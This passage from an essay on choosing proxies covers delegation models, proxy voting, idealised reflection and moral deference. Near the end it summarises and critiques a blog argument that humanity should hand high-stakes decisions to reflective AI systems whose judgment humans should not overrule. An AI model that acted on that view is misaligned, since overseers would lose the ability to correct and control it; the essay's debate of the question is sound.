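| 0.2 | 10 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 13.5 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

So in this example, delegation beats advice whenever the advice is worth anything. Mara's intuition might be that she should take advice from people she half trusts and give control only to people she trusts completely. The model suggests that people she half trusts are precisely the ones whose advice loses the most on the way to her. (This depends on the decision having many possible answers. If the only question is whether to fund the hospice at all, and she would follow the trustee's recommendation either way, advice and delegation come to the same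 thing.)

Dessein's general result is that a principal prefers to delegate if the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with her uncertainty. If Mara learned enough to narrow the right amount to a range of 20 units, the most overspending she should accept would fall from about 14 units to about 6. She might therefore be right to dismiss a trustee because she has read more about hospices, even if the trustee hasn't changed.

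### Limits and vetoes

Mara can do better than full delegation by setting a spending limit in advance. In this model, the best limit is the top of the range minus the trustee's bias. If the trustee overspends by 10 units, a limit of 40 units reduces her expected loss from 0.04 to about 0.029. If the trustee overspends by 20, a limit of 30 units reduces it from 0.16 to about 0.075, which is slightly better than deciding alone. The threshold of 0.289 therefore applies to a choice between full delegation and deciding alone.

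A veto is much less useful. Dessein finds that keeping one typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Even if Mara never used her veto, a trustee who expected her to review his proposals would choose them partly for what she would accept, so she would learn less about the hospice from them. A limit she fixes in advance avoids this problem because his proposals can't change it.

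### The assumption behind the result

The case for delegation depends heavily on the trustee's ideal action rising and falling with Mara's. His knowledge is useful to her because when the hospice needs 10 more units, he wants to spend 10 more. Wolitzky lists a version of this among the model's formal assumptions: both parties' ideal actions rise with the state.

It is easy to work out what happens without it. Suppose the trustee's ideal action is 1/2 + *k*(θ − 1/2) + *d*, where *k* is how strongly he responds to the state and *d* is how far he is from Mara on average. If he decides, her expected loss is

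(1 − *k*)²/12 + *d*².

The original model has *k* = 1 and *d* = *b*. A trustee with *k* = 0 wants to give the hospice 25 units no matter what. He agrees with Mara perfectly on average, but her loss is 1/12, the same as if she ignored him and guessed. If he wants some other fixed amount, he is worse than a guess. An egoist who wants the whole fund for his own comfort may be like this, since his comfort doesn't depend on how many patients the hospice has. If a trustee has no average bias but responds half as strongly as Mara would like, her loss is only about 0.021. If he responds in the opposite direction, with *k* = −1, her loss is 0.333, and he does more harm the more he knows.

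The trustee can differ from Mara in how much he gives on average and in whether he responds to the same facts. The second difference is easier to overlook. Mara can test for it by asking what he would give a hospice with 10 patients and one with 40. If he would give both the same amount, his average doesn't matter, however close it is to hers.

The model also assumes that the trustee is already informed. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, study an expert who chooses how much to learn about what is best for the decision-maker and what is best for himself. If he has the authority to decide, he learns only what serves his own purposes. If he can only advise her, he has reason to learn what matters to both of them, because otherwise she will discount his advice. For some problems this makes advice better than delegation, which reverses the ranking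 in the table. If Mara's trustee hasn't done his research yet, and some of it would interest only her, he may be more useful to her if she keeps control of the money and has him advise her.

### Should the proxy be as similar as possible?

The *ally principle* recommends choosing the proxy whose preferences are closest to one's own. *Richer Cheap Talk*, a student thesis on models of advice, quotes Bendor, Glazer and Hammond, who in 2001 called it a piece of wisdom older than Rome. The principle follows from the delegation model because a smaller *b* means a smaller loss. But this comparison holds the proxies' knowledge fixed and assumes that the choice of proxy doesn't change how anyone else behaves.

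Candidates often differ in knowledge. Suppose Mara's sister wants exactly what Mara wants but knows nothing about hospices. If the sister decides, the expected loss is 0.083, the same as if Mara had kept the decision. The trustee with a bias of 0.2 is the better choice. More generally, the expected loss is *b*² plus the average squared error in the proxy's own estimate of the state, so Mara can accept more bias in return for a more accurate estimate, or the reverse.

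Dessein also identifies cases where the principal should give control to an intermediary. Suppose the trustee's bias is 0.3. Mara shouldn't delegate to him, since her loss would be 0.09, and his advice would be worthless to her. Suppose also that her niece is half as fond of the hospice as he is, with a bias of 0.15. He would tell the niece more than he would tell Mara, because he has less to gain from exaggerating to someone who partly agrees with him. If the niece decides after hearing his advice, Mara's expected loss is about 0.066. A niece who shared Mara's preferences exactly would get the same useless advice as Mara, so Mara does better with a niece who partly shares the trustee's bias.

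The best-known exception comes from monetary policy. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that the public can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Surprise inflation can raise employment for a while, so a banker who shares the public's preferences is tempted to create some. Workers and firms know this and build the expected inflation into wages, so inflation rises with no lasting gain in employment. If people know that the banker cares less about employment, they expect less inflation, and actual inflation is lower too.

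In a simple example with invented numbers, the public cares equally about squared inflation and the squared gap between employment and a target 2 points above its normal level. Employment equals its normal level plus surprise inflation plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 2 points. The banker can respond to the shock after wages are set.

| Banker's weight on employment (the public's is 1) | Expected inflation | Public's average loss |
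| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 7.0 |
| 0 | 0% | 8.0 |

The banker who matches the public is the worst of the four. But the one who cares only about inflation isn't the best either, because she does nothing to help employment in a slump. Rogoff's banker should therefore be more conservative than the public but still give some weight to employment.

Bargaining gives people a similar reason to appoint someone different from themselves. Suppose Mara wants to sell a cottage to add to her fund. She would accept as little as 10 units, the buyer would pay up to 30, and they would normally split the difference at 20. If she hands the sale to a representative who refuses anything below 20, splitting the difference between 20 and 30 gives a price of 25. But the buyer can do the same. If his representative refuses to pay more than 20, the price goes back to 20.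 If either representative is any tougher, there is no sale, and Mara and the buyer lose the 20 units they could have gained between them.

In both cases the proxy's preferences help by changing what other people expect. This only works if those people know about the preferences and believe that nobody will overrule the proxy. If Mara could phone her representative and tell him to accept 15, the buyer would wait for the call. She therefore has to really give up control, and live with the result if the representative turns down an offer she would gladly have accepted. Most of what her trustee does doesn't depend on other people's expectations. How ill hospice patients are, for example, has nothing to do with his reputation for toughness, so the ally principle is a reasonable default for ordinary spending.

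### Lessons from proxy voting

Research on voting describes in more detail what closeness might mean. In proxy voting, people who don't want to vote themselves transfer their votes to someone else. If that person can pass the votes on, the system is called liquid democracy, which the German Pirate Party has used for internal decisions. Harding (2023), in *Proxy Selection in Transitive Proxy Voting*, argues that people first narrow the candidates to those who seem to represent their interests, then choose among them for competence, honesty or any other reason.

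In her example, a voter wants Britain to stay in the European Union but can't rank the looser relationships. The voter's friend Alice is exceptionally knowledgeable about the subject and would be an excellent proxy, except that she prefers leaving without a deal to staying. The voter decides not to choose Alice, without concluding that she is ill-informed or dishonest. On this view, a proxy's knowledge can't compensate for strong disagreement, whereas in the delegation model it can compensate for moderate disagreement.

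Harding turns the first step into a precise rule, called SUBSET. A voter with some opinions but not a complete ranking may choose anyone who shares every comparison she has already made. For example, suppose Mara prefers the hospice to a school but doesn't know where to place a clinic. The rule admits anyone who prefers the hospice to the school, wherever they put the clinic. It also works along a chain. If Mara's proxy passes her vote to someone who shares all of his opinions, that person shares all of hers too. Harding calls this property "Zero Regret", and proves that SUBSET is the only rule that combines it with three other plausible conditions:

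- A voter with any set of opinions could find a permitted proxy in some possible electorate.
- Whether one person may represent another depends only on the opinions of those two people.
- If someone is a permitted proxy, so is anyone who agrees with the voter at least as much and disagrees no more.

The name "Zero Regret" suggests more than the rule guarantees, because the rule only checks a proxy's agreement with Mara on questions she has already answered. It could permit one proxy who puts the clinic first and another who puts it last, even though where to put the clinic is the question she wants help with. The rule can also be too strict. If candidates' views on ten yes-or-no questions were independent coin flips, only about one in a thousand would agree with her on all ten. When nobody qualifies, the voter in Harding's model has to cast a default vote herself.

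*On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (2023) shows that a proxy who agrees with voters' stated opinions can still produce a very poor outcome. One of its proofs uses an election in which every voter would favour a proposal but none has said so. A single proxy who knows only their stated views may miss it. In the worst cases, the best outcome would satisfy more voters than the actual outcome by a factor that grows in proportion to the size of the electorate. Even with full information, finding the positions a proxy should advertise to get the best result is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

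Harding is also sceptical of dividing the decisions among several proxies. If Mara lets a different friend compare each pair of options, she could end up with the hospice ranked above the clinic, the clinic above the school, and the school above the hospice. Harding thinks it would be odd to accept a ranking from one's proxies that one would consider irrational in oneself.

Another line of research asks what happens when everyone chooses the nearest proxy. Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016), in *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, consider a large population in which only a few people vote, and everyone else gives their vote to the active voter with the most similar views. They measure how close the outcome comes to what the whole population would have chosen. The answer depends on how the votes are combined:

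- If the group adopts the median position, using proxies never makes the outcome less accurate. It always selects the active voter closest to the population's median.
- If the group takes the average, proxies help on average but not always. Suppose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the active voters are at 1/4, 1/4 and 1. Their simple average is exactly right at 1/2, but with proxies it becomes 17/32.
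- If there are many independent yes-or-no issues, nearly everyone who usually sides with the majority chooses the same proxy, and the result is a "dictatorship of the best expert". The expert is simply the active voter who agrees with the majority most often. This is an improvement if there are few active voters or opinion is closely divided.

*Representative Proxy Voting* (2020) adds conditions on the proxies' positions. If these cover the range of opinion well enough, the outcome stays within a chosen distance of the result of direct voting, at least under voting rules that elect any candidate who would beat each of the others head to head.

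Cohensius and colleagues assume that people choose the nearest proxy, so their results don't show that this is the best choice for an individual. Sometimes a more distant proxy is better. Suppose Mara and three others are setting a budget by averaging their votes. The others vote for 60 units and she wants 40. A proxy who agrees with her would bring the average to 55, but one who votes for 0, like the tough representative discussed earlier, would bring it to 45. Under the median rule, the extreme proxy would gain her nothing, since nobody can move the median closer to their own position by exaggerating. The ally principle is therefore safer for Mara under the median rule than under averaging.

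### Judging a candidate

None of this research is about choosing a trustee for one's savings, but it suggests what Mara should look for. The trustee's preferences should be close to hers on the questions the trustee will actually face. A candidate who shares her opinions about politics and music may still respond to entirely different facts about hospices than she would. Asking candidates about hypothetical cases is probably more informative than asking about their general principles, because almost anyone will say they want less suffering. She should worry less about a steady, predictable bias, since she can limit the damage with a spending cap.

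Mara should ask what the trustee knows and what he will bother to find out. If he will make decisions for years, what he finds out may matter more. Following Deimen and Szalay, she should expect an independent trustee to investigate whatever interests him. A former nurse might learn a great deal about pain relief at the hospice and never ask whether the money would do more good abroad. If Mara cares about that question, she needs a trustee who is interested in it too.

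His preferences also have to stay much the same once he controls the money. People who want grants will flatter him, he will make friends at the places he funds, and he may come to enjoy being important. Some of this could happen to a faithful proxy too, but only a faithful proxy would be breaking his instructions if he changed his aims. In the delegation model, unpredictable changes in a proxy's bias increase Mara's expected loss even when they average out. Suppose a candidate has a bias of 0.1 today, but is equally likely to end up at 0.4 or at −0.2. The average is still 0.1, but Mara's expected loss is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10, which is worse than deciding alone. With a candidate who stays at 0.2, her loss is only 0.04. She should therefore prefer someone who has already handled other people's money without changing much, even if he agrees with her less. She could also release the fund in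 instalments, although this would weaken a tough negotiator, whose usefulness depends on her not being able to replace him.

Finally, a private proxy, like a member of Parliament, can affect people he does not represent. Burke thought that a member for Bristol should serve the city's interests as part of a larger national whole. If Mara wants less suffering in the world, her own preferences already count any suffering the trustee causes, so a trustee whose preferences are close to hers will usually avoid causing it. That closeness gives much less protection against harms that involve no suffering, such as a broken promise to a donor. It gives almost none if she wants a comfortable old age, because a trustee could secure one by cheating the builders of her retirement cottage and still have a bias of exactly zero. If she had picked him because he was ruthless, she would also find it hard to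 disclaim responsibility.

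## Whether another person's values can serve better than one's own

In the delegation model, any difference between the trustee's preferences and Mara's counts against him. His knowledge can make up for the difference, but the difference itself is an advantage only in special cases such as bargaining. But Mara might believe that the trustee is wiser than she is about what matters, and want to put him in charge for that reason. A short argument suggests that she can't gain anything by doing so.

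### Why nobody else's values could be better

1. What is best by Mara's lights is whatever her reflective preferences rank highest.
2. After ideal reflection, the trustee would choose whatever his own reflective preferences rank highest.
3. If the two rankings have the same option at the top, he chooses what she would have chosen. If they don't, he chooses something that hers places no higher than her own favourite.
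4. So by Mara's lights, his values can equal hers but never beat them.

Let *U*(*x*) be the rating of option *x* under Mara's reflective preferences, and let *x*\* be the option with the highest rating. Then *U*(*y*) ≤ *U*(*x*\*) for any option *y* the trustee picks.

Mara's altruism doesn't make the patients' values a better guide for her than her own reflective preferences. She may want the patients' values to guide the spending, but that wish is itself one of her preferences. If it survived reflection, her reflective preferences would favor doing what the patients want, and following those preferences would be at least as good by her own standards as obeying the patients directly.

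The argument is nearly a tautology, so it is hard to fault but doesn't settle much. It only shows what is best by Mara's own standards. If there are objective truths about what matters, she could reflect perfectly and still get them wrong, and someone with the right values would do better by the objective standard. The argument also assumes that Mara and the trustee have the same options, which is false if the trustee is a tough negotiator who gets offers she would never receive. More importantly, it compares what two people would want after ideal reflection, and it assumes that such reflection would lead Mara to one particular ranking.

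### People as they are

Neither Mara nor the trustee has done any ideal reflection. Suppose we score every way of spending the fund by Mara's reflective preferences, with the best possible way scoring 100. After ideal reflection, the trustee would make a choice that scores 90, because he cares slightly too much about hospices. But today Mara gives to whichever charity's appeal upset her most recently, which scores 60, while the trustee has thought about these questions for years and would make a choice that scores 75. The argument above compares the ideal scores of 100 and 90, but Mara has to choose between the actual scores of 60 and 75.

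Someone else's values can be better than one's own in the ordinary sense that they are closer to what one would want on reflection than one's present preferences are. Suppose Mara currently cares most about suffering in her own town, but would come to care equally about suffering abroad if she thought about it for long enough. If the trustee already cares equally about both, he looks biased relative to her present preferences, even though she is the biased one relative to her reflective preferences.

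But Mara can't see the scores. She has to believe, without yet knowing why, that she would come to agree with the trustee, because if she knew why, she could change her mind and keep the money. This is a strange position, but people who have lost many arguments to the same friend are often in it.

She could also do more thinking herself. If a year of reading would raise her score from 60 to 80, she should probably read, unless the patients can't wait a year.

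### What an ideal self would advise

Even if reflective preferences are the right standard, Mara shouldn't necessarily do what her ideal self would do. The philosophers Peter Railton and Michael Smith distinguish what an idealised person would want for herself from what she would want for the actual person she is advising. In Railton's 1986 account, a person's good depends on what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to pursue, if that ideal self were about to take the actual self's place.

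Michael Smith, adapting an example from Gary Watson, describes a man who has just suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racquet. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court, because he may well lose control if he gets that close to his opponent.

The same difference can determine whether someone should appoint a proxy. Ideal Mara has perfect self-control and knows all about hospitals, so she would keep the fund herself and save the trustee's fee. But actual Mara gives 5 units to anyone who cries in front of her, so ideal Mara would want her to hand the money to a trustee. Following the supposedly unbeatable standard can therefore mean letting somebody else decide.

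The distinction between actual and ideal Mara also matters for a faithful proxy. Ideal Mara, having listened to all the music in the world, might love difficult modern opera, but if the trustee bought tickets for actual Mara on those grounds, she would be miserable.

An adviser can also be too ideal to be useful. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe discusses Roderick Firth's proposal that moral judgements are correct if they match the reactions of an ideal observer who knows, among other things, every non-ethical fact. Firth accepted that any plausible description of this observer would be a partial description of God. Ben-Moshe objects that it is then unclear how anyone could know such an observer's reactions, or why those reactions should bind or motivate us.

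Ben-Moshe instead develops Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, which people can build out of ordinary experience. We judge others and find them judging us, so we learn to see our conduct through their eyes. We then notice that some of these judges are badly informed or have a stake in the matter. Because we want to deserve praise and not merely receive it, we imagine a judge without those faults. This spectator may still share its society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, for example, "everyone concerned" might include only slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which the spectator represents any person at all and must consider everyone an action affects.

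This theory is about moral judgement, not what Mara wants, but it suggests that a real proxy could offer impartiality. When Mara weighs her own comfort against a stranger's pain, she has a stake in the outcome. A trustee with no stake in either might come closer to how she would weigh them on reflection.

### When reflection has no single result

There may be no single ranking that Mara would reach. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that the verdicts of an idealised self can be the final standard of what a person should value. In Carlsmith's view, people's attitudes are jumbled and need some process to turn them into clear values, and different processes may produce different values. So someone has to say which process counts, and he thinks all the obvious ways to do this have problems.

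One way is to pick a process that would be best for anybody, such as giving the person all the relevant information. But the order in which Mara learns things could affect what she ends up valuing. And facts alone can't settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sakes. If she knew exactly how much pain the hospice relieves and how comfortable her retirement would be, she would still have to decide how much each matters.

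A person who had all the information would be extremely strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal in terms Carlsmith could understand, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It isn't obvious that Carlsmith should believe him.

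Mara's present attitudes could instead determine which process of reflection to use. But she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about what to value, and it is unclear why her attitudes about reflection should overrule her other attitudes. Someone who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't has two conflicting desires, and it takes an argument to show that the wish should take priority. This approach also makes it impossible for Mara to choose the wrong process, though people surely can. Carlsmith describes people who now care more about other things but would come to see time in a bliss-inducing machine as the highest good if they tried it. They might discover how good the experience is, or they might just get addicted.

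Finally, Mara's ideal self could choose the process, but this is circular, because we need a process to find out who her ideal self is. A process would pass far too easily if Mara only had to endorse it afterwards. If somebody brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful for it. Adding more checks doesn't clearly help either. Even if ten copies of Mara spent a thousand years on every step of her reasoning, a hundred copies might find a mistake that the ten had missed.

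These arguments show only that reflection might have no single result. How far people's reflections converge is partly an empirical question. Carlsmith also accepts that his possible ideal selves could still agree on a lot despite their disagreements. Hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they agree on little else. Mara's trustee can similarly be sure that she wouldn't want him to burn the money.

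Still, indeterminacy weakens the claim that Mara's own reflection is unbeatable. Suppose she would favour a hospice if she visited patients before reading the medical literature, but research on pain if she read the literature first. The scores below are invented, on the assumption that we can compare the two versions of her.

| Plan | Score if she visits patients first | Score if she reads first |
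| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything to the hospice | 100 | 40 |
| Everything to research | 40 | 100 |
| Half to each | 80 | 80 |

If Mara reflects only once, she ends up with a plan that one version of her rates at 100 and the other at 40, for an average of 70. A trustee who has always preferred to split the money gets 80 from both. Neither version of Mara would think he had made the best choice, but both would prefer it to the other version's choice. (She could of course split the money herself, if she knew how both versions would turn out.)

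### Good and bad reasons to defer to reflection

Gloor calls a person's values *under-defined* if even complete knowledge of her beliefs and psychology wouldn't identify a unique set of values as hers. He thinks this is often harmless. Many gaps make no difference to what the person does, and someone who understands her options may be happy to leave a question open. Under-definition becomes a problem if she would have reflected differently had she realised she was relying on a doubtful assumption, for example that the right answer would eventually become clear.

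To show how easily the result could vary, Gloor considers how someone would set up an ideal place to think. If the person goes alone, years of loneliness may affect her conclusions. If she brings friends, she may come to share their values because she likes them. If all the world's urgent problems are on hold while she thinks, she may be less inclined to build her life around solving them. She could also encounter arguments or sequences of experiences that exploit quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a piece of candy so delicious that people would give up everything else they value to eat more of it, and would feel as if they had discovered a candy-based morality.

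He concludes that there is no correct point at which everyone should stop keeping an open mind and start forming convictions. But he thinks some reasons for doing either are better than others.

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the matter to future reflection | Being unsure after really trying to form a view; suspecting that one's picture of the options is badly incomplete | Never having practised forming views; noticing that other people have different intuitions; assuming without much thought that nothing matters unless morality is objective |
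| Forming convictions early | Being unable to help it, while understanding the rival views well; distrusting one's ability to avoid unwanted changes of mind | Thinking that nobody can be wrong about their values unless morality is objective; thinking that a rational person must have complete preferences |

The list assumes that Gloor is right to reject moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. This assumption matters most when deciding how much weight to give other people's intuitions. If there is a fact about whether the hospice or the school deserves the money more, and thoughtful people disagree with Mara, that is some evidence that she has made a mistake. But if there are several defensible answers, the disagreement may only reflect differences between her and them. Gloor compares this to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter can reasonably interpret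 in different ways.

Gloor writes about people's own reflection, but his reasons also seem useful for instructing a trustee. If Mara has tried hard to compare a year of severe pain for one person with a month of it for twelve, and still has no idea which is worse, she loses little by leaving that to the trustee's judgement, or to his guess about what hers would be. But if she is certain that she never wants to fund a clinic that humiliates its patients, and worries that a clever argument could persuade either of them to do so, she should write it down as a fixed rule.

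### The future self as a proxy

An older Mara will spend whatever Mara doesn't spend this year. In that sense, almost everyone appoints their future self as an independent proxy, usually without asking whether that person is suitable.

If reflection can lead to very different conclusions, the older Mara's advantage over other candidates may be smaller than it seems. Ten years of unplanned experiences will change where her reflection starts, so her conclusions could be quite far from those Mara would reach if she started today. Some people who take this possibility seriously suggest that one's future self may be hardly a better proxy than a reasonable stranger.

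One reply is that divergence needn't be random. The older Mara will share Mara's memories, culture and habits of thought, so her conclusions are likely to be closer to Mara's than a stranger's would be. A stronger reply is that people's reflective preferences may be partly selfish or partial. Suppose Mara would always want to spend 30 of the 100 units on her own old age and 70 on relieving suffering. The older Mara also wants those 30 units to go to Mara, because she is Mara, but a stranger with parallel values would want to spend them on himself.

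This reply doesn't help with the other 70 units. For those, the older Mara's only advantage is whatever similarity she retains to the present Mara, and a stranger who has thought more carefully about suffering could well be the better choice. So Mara might sensibly keep the money for her retirement and let somebody else give away the rest. The older Mara is also the better proxy for Mara's affection for her sister, because she will probably still love her sister, whom the stranger has never met.

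### Taking someone's word on moral questions

Some philosophers think there is something wrong with taking anyone's word on moral questions, so they might object to Mara trusting the trustee's judgement even if he really is wiser than she is. In an example from Alison Hills (2009), Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she believes a reliable friend who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Covaci (2019) contrasts deferring to a professor about physics, which seems fine, with deferring to a moral expert about capital punishment, which seems wrong.

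Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why, or work out for herself what that implies about wearing leather shoes. Hills argues that this understanding is important for being a good person and for acting well, so people usually have strong reasons to think moral questions through rather than simply defer. Sarah McGrath (2009) treats the oddness of deference as a puzzle, especially for moral realists. If there are moral facts, it is not obvious why learning them from someone else should seem stranger than asking for directions to a stadium.

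Paulina Sliwa (2012) defends moral testimony by pointing out that people ask each other for moral advice all the time. They often do so because they know they are too angry or too involved to judge well, which seems sensible, even admirable. David Enoch argues that if Mara knows the trustee makes fewer moral mistakes than she does, refusing to defer to him makes her more likely to wrong somebody. Suppose she would treat applicants unfairly in 15 out of 50 grants and he would do so in 5. If she relied on her own judgement to understand morality better, she would find it hard to justify that choice to the ten additional applicants she treated unfairly.

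*Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick, 2024) offers some evidence about why deference seems bad. It tests Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that people who defer on moral questions seem not to be true to themselves. In one study, 451 people read about Eleanor, who either believed her friend about a moral question or thought it through and reached the same conclusion. In a second study, with about 900 people, some participants instead read that Eleanor wanted to know how to cook meat.

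| Study and topic | Response to the friend | Average feeling about Eleanor | Average agreement that she is true to herself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1, morality (scale 1 to 5) | Thinks it through | 3.60 | 3.82 |
| | Defers | 2.86 | 2.50 |
| Study 2, morality (scale 1 to 7) | Thinks it through | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| | Defers | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Study 2, cooking (scale 1 to 7) | Looks into it | 4.94 | 5.60 |
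| | Defers | 4.94 | 4.85 |

People liked Eleanor less when she deferred about morality, and seeming less true to herself statistically explained part of the difference. Deferring about cooking also made her seem a little less true to herself, but people didn't like her any less for it. Reactions to moral deference were mild, with average ratings close to the neutral midpoints of 3 and 4. Participants mostly gave Eleanor credit for thinking for herself rather than condemning her for trusting a friend.

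It isn't clear that they were right to care about authenticity. Brick notes that they may have suspected Eleanor of being a poser who wanted her friend's approval. Posing is bad, but someone can defer without posing. Mogensen thinks the ideal of authenticity doesn't survive philosophical scrutiny. If so, the intuition against deference would lose much of its force. Another possible explanation comes from James Andow, who found that people were less willing to call a moral belief knowledge when it came from testimony, perhaps because they expect more disagreement and deception about morality.

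Hills's objection seems to apply mostly to Mara's wish to be a good and thoughtful person. Patients in pain don't benefit from her understanding why the trustee helped them. She can also defer now and understand later, just as Eleanor could stop eating meat tonight and read about it next week. But Mara has a more practical reason to want some understanding, because without it she can't tell whether a new decision fits the reasons behind the old ones, so she may not notice if the trustee's judgement gets worse.

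### Recognising a better judge

Enoch's argument helps only if Mara can tell that the trustee makes fewer moral mistakes. She can judge a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains, but she has no similar way to check whether the hospice deserved the money more than the school. McGrath has also raised this problem. If Mara rates candidates by how often they agree with her, she may just find the person most like herself, and if she is wrong about morality, that person will be wrong too.

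Nearly everyone agrees with her on the cases she is certain about, such as whether it is fine to torment patients for fun. She could reject the few who disagree, but she can't use those cases to identify who is best at the hard ones.

Past disagreements are more informative. Suppose Mara and the trustee have disagreed about 20 moral questions over the years. She has since adopted his view on 15 of them, he has adopted hers on 2, and they still disagree about the other 3. She now thinks he was right in most of these disagreements. If they disagree about a new question, she has some reason to expect that she will come to agree with him again.

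However, the trustee might just be very persuasive. Carlsmith considers testing for this by asking whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If he could have talked Mara into the opposite view just as easily, her 15 changes of mind are better evidence of his charm than of his wisdom. The test isn't perfect, because people also become attached to whatever town they grew up in, and we don't usually consider this brainwashing. But Mara can at least give more weight to the times she changed her mind after he had left the room.

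Mara can also look at how the trustee reasons. He should get his facts right, notice when his principles have ugly consequences, and sometimes change his mind even when doing so is to his disadvantage. Judging this requires her views about good reasoning but not her view about the hospice and the school, so the process isn't hopelessly circular. Ben-Moshe discusses a deeper version of the worry, that any standard of judgement seems to need a further standard to justify it. Mara can't escape this problem by refusing to defer, because she would also need a standard for trusting herself. She can't easily detect an error that she and the trustee share, which is a reason to ask somebody from a different background what they think of him.

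### Raz's test

Mara can use Joseph Raz's theory of authority to decide how far to trust someone without settling whose values are better overall. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues for what he calls the normal justification thesis, that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. She should then let his directives replace her own judgement rather than weigh them alongside it.

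Some arithmetic shows why replacement makes sense. Suppose Mara is right about 60% of yes-or-no decisions, the trustee is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 44% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), and he will be right in about 73% of those cases (0.32/0.44). If she overrules him every time they disagree, she will be right 60% of the time, as she would be without him. Overruling him helps only if she can identify disagreements where she is more likely to be right than he is.

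Mara can sometimes overrule the trustee, if his mistake is clear. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones with the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers contains a decimal fraction, a whole-number answer must be wrong, and anybody can see this without redoing the addition. An answer that is wrong by thousands may be impossible to spot without checking every line. Similarly, Mara could overrule the trustee if he sends money to a hospice that closed last year, while accepting his view about which of two open hospices is better.

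The test applies separately to each subject, so the trustee may pass it on questions about hospices but fail it on anything to do with Mara's sister. Raz also recognises that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which may be why even a perfectly accurate matchmaker shouldn't choose people's spouses for them.

The test doesn't specify which reasons apply to Mara. If they come from her desires, as subjectivists believe, the trustee passes by bringing about more of what she would want on reflection. If some reasons are objective, he might pass by directing her towards something that she doesn't want and never will. Either way, he doesn't need admirable values of his own, and having them isn't enough if he is hopeless with money. A selfish trustee would pass if he gave excellent directions for a fee.

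### Choosing by quality of reflection

Most of the tests so far measure how close a proxy's conclusions are to Mara's. She could instead choose whoever reflects best and accept their conclusions, whatever they are. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a version of this for humanity as a whole, arguing that it should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments, instead of to systems that preserve roughly the values people have today.

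Bentham's Bulldog expects such systems to be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster, and compares letting humans overrule them to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Most past societies made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Advice alone might not correct these mistakes, because people who become convinced they should give away most of their money rarely do.

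The essay also roughly ranks three possible futures: an optimal one that follows the right values, a compromise that follows a mixture of reasonable values, and an unguided one that follows no particular values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise future has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided future has less than 10% of the value of a compromise. An unguided future would then have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. With differences this large, even a modest improvement in the chance of getting ethics right would outweigh nearly everything else. But these guesses depend heavily on how much good one thinks distant resources could do, for example by supporting enormous numbers of happy digital minds.

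One objection is that people might not like the results. Someone can care about particular things, such as nature or less suffering, without caring about "whatever is good" as such. Philosophers call the first kind of concern *de re* and the second *de dicto*. If Mara's concern is only *de re*, and a wise proxy discovers that something other than suffering matters most, she may see no reason to let the proxy pursue that instead.

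One reply is that we have reason to do what we would want on reflection. If you are about to drink something and would refuse it if you knew it was poisoned, you have a reason not to drink it. That seems right, but in this example you already want to avoid being poisoned and are mistaken only about how to do so. Carlsmith warns that people may find idealisation attractive because they confuse it with fixing such mistakes. It is much less obvious that Mara should stop caring about suffering because a wiser being, or a wiser Mara, would care about something else.

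Bentham's Bulldog also argues that we should expect unfamiliar values anyway. Either people lock in their present values, which would be as frightening as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs, or values will drift until they are unrecognisable. So having values that end up alien to us isn't a special disadvantage of reflective AI systems. This is a good reply to anyone who compares a proxy with perfect preservation of their values, since perfect preservation isn't available. But the speed and direction of drift matter. Mara will have somewhat different values when she is 80, but that is no reason for her to be indifferent between a trustee who shares her values now and one who never has.

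The proposal is that, if there are no objective moral truths, AI systems should follow a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if 50% of people would end up with one theory of population ethics, 30% with another and 20% with a third, the theories would get votes in those proportions. But the percentages may depend on how people reflect. If they do, someone has to choose a process of reflection before anyone can count the votes, and that choice may determine which theory wins.

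A related worry is that reflection might push the systems towards neat, consistent theories that nobody wants. Bentham's Bulldog responds that if rationality requires consistency, we should welcome this, and if it doesn't, good philosophers won't care about consistency. But a system could favor consistency only because its training rewarded it, just as some human philosophers seem to like tidy theories more than their arguments justify.

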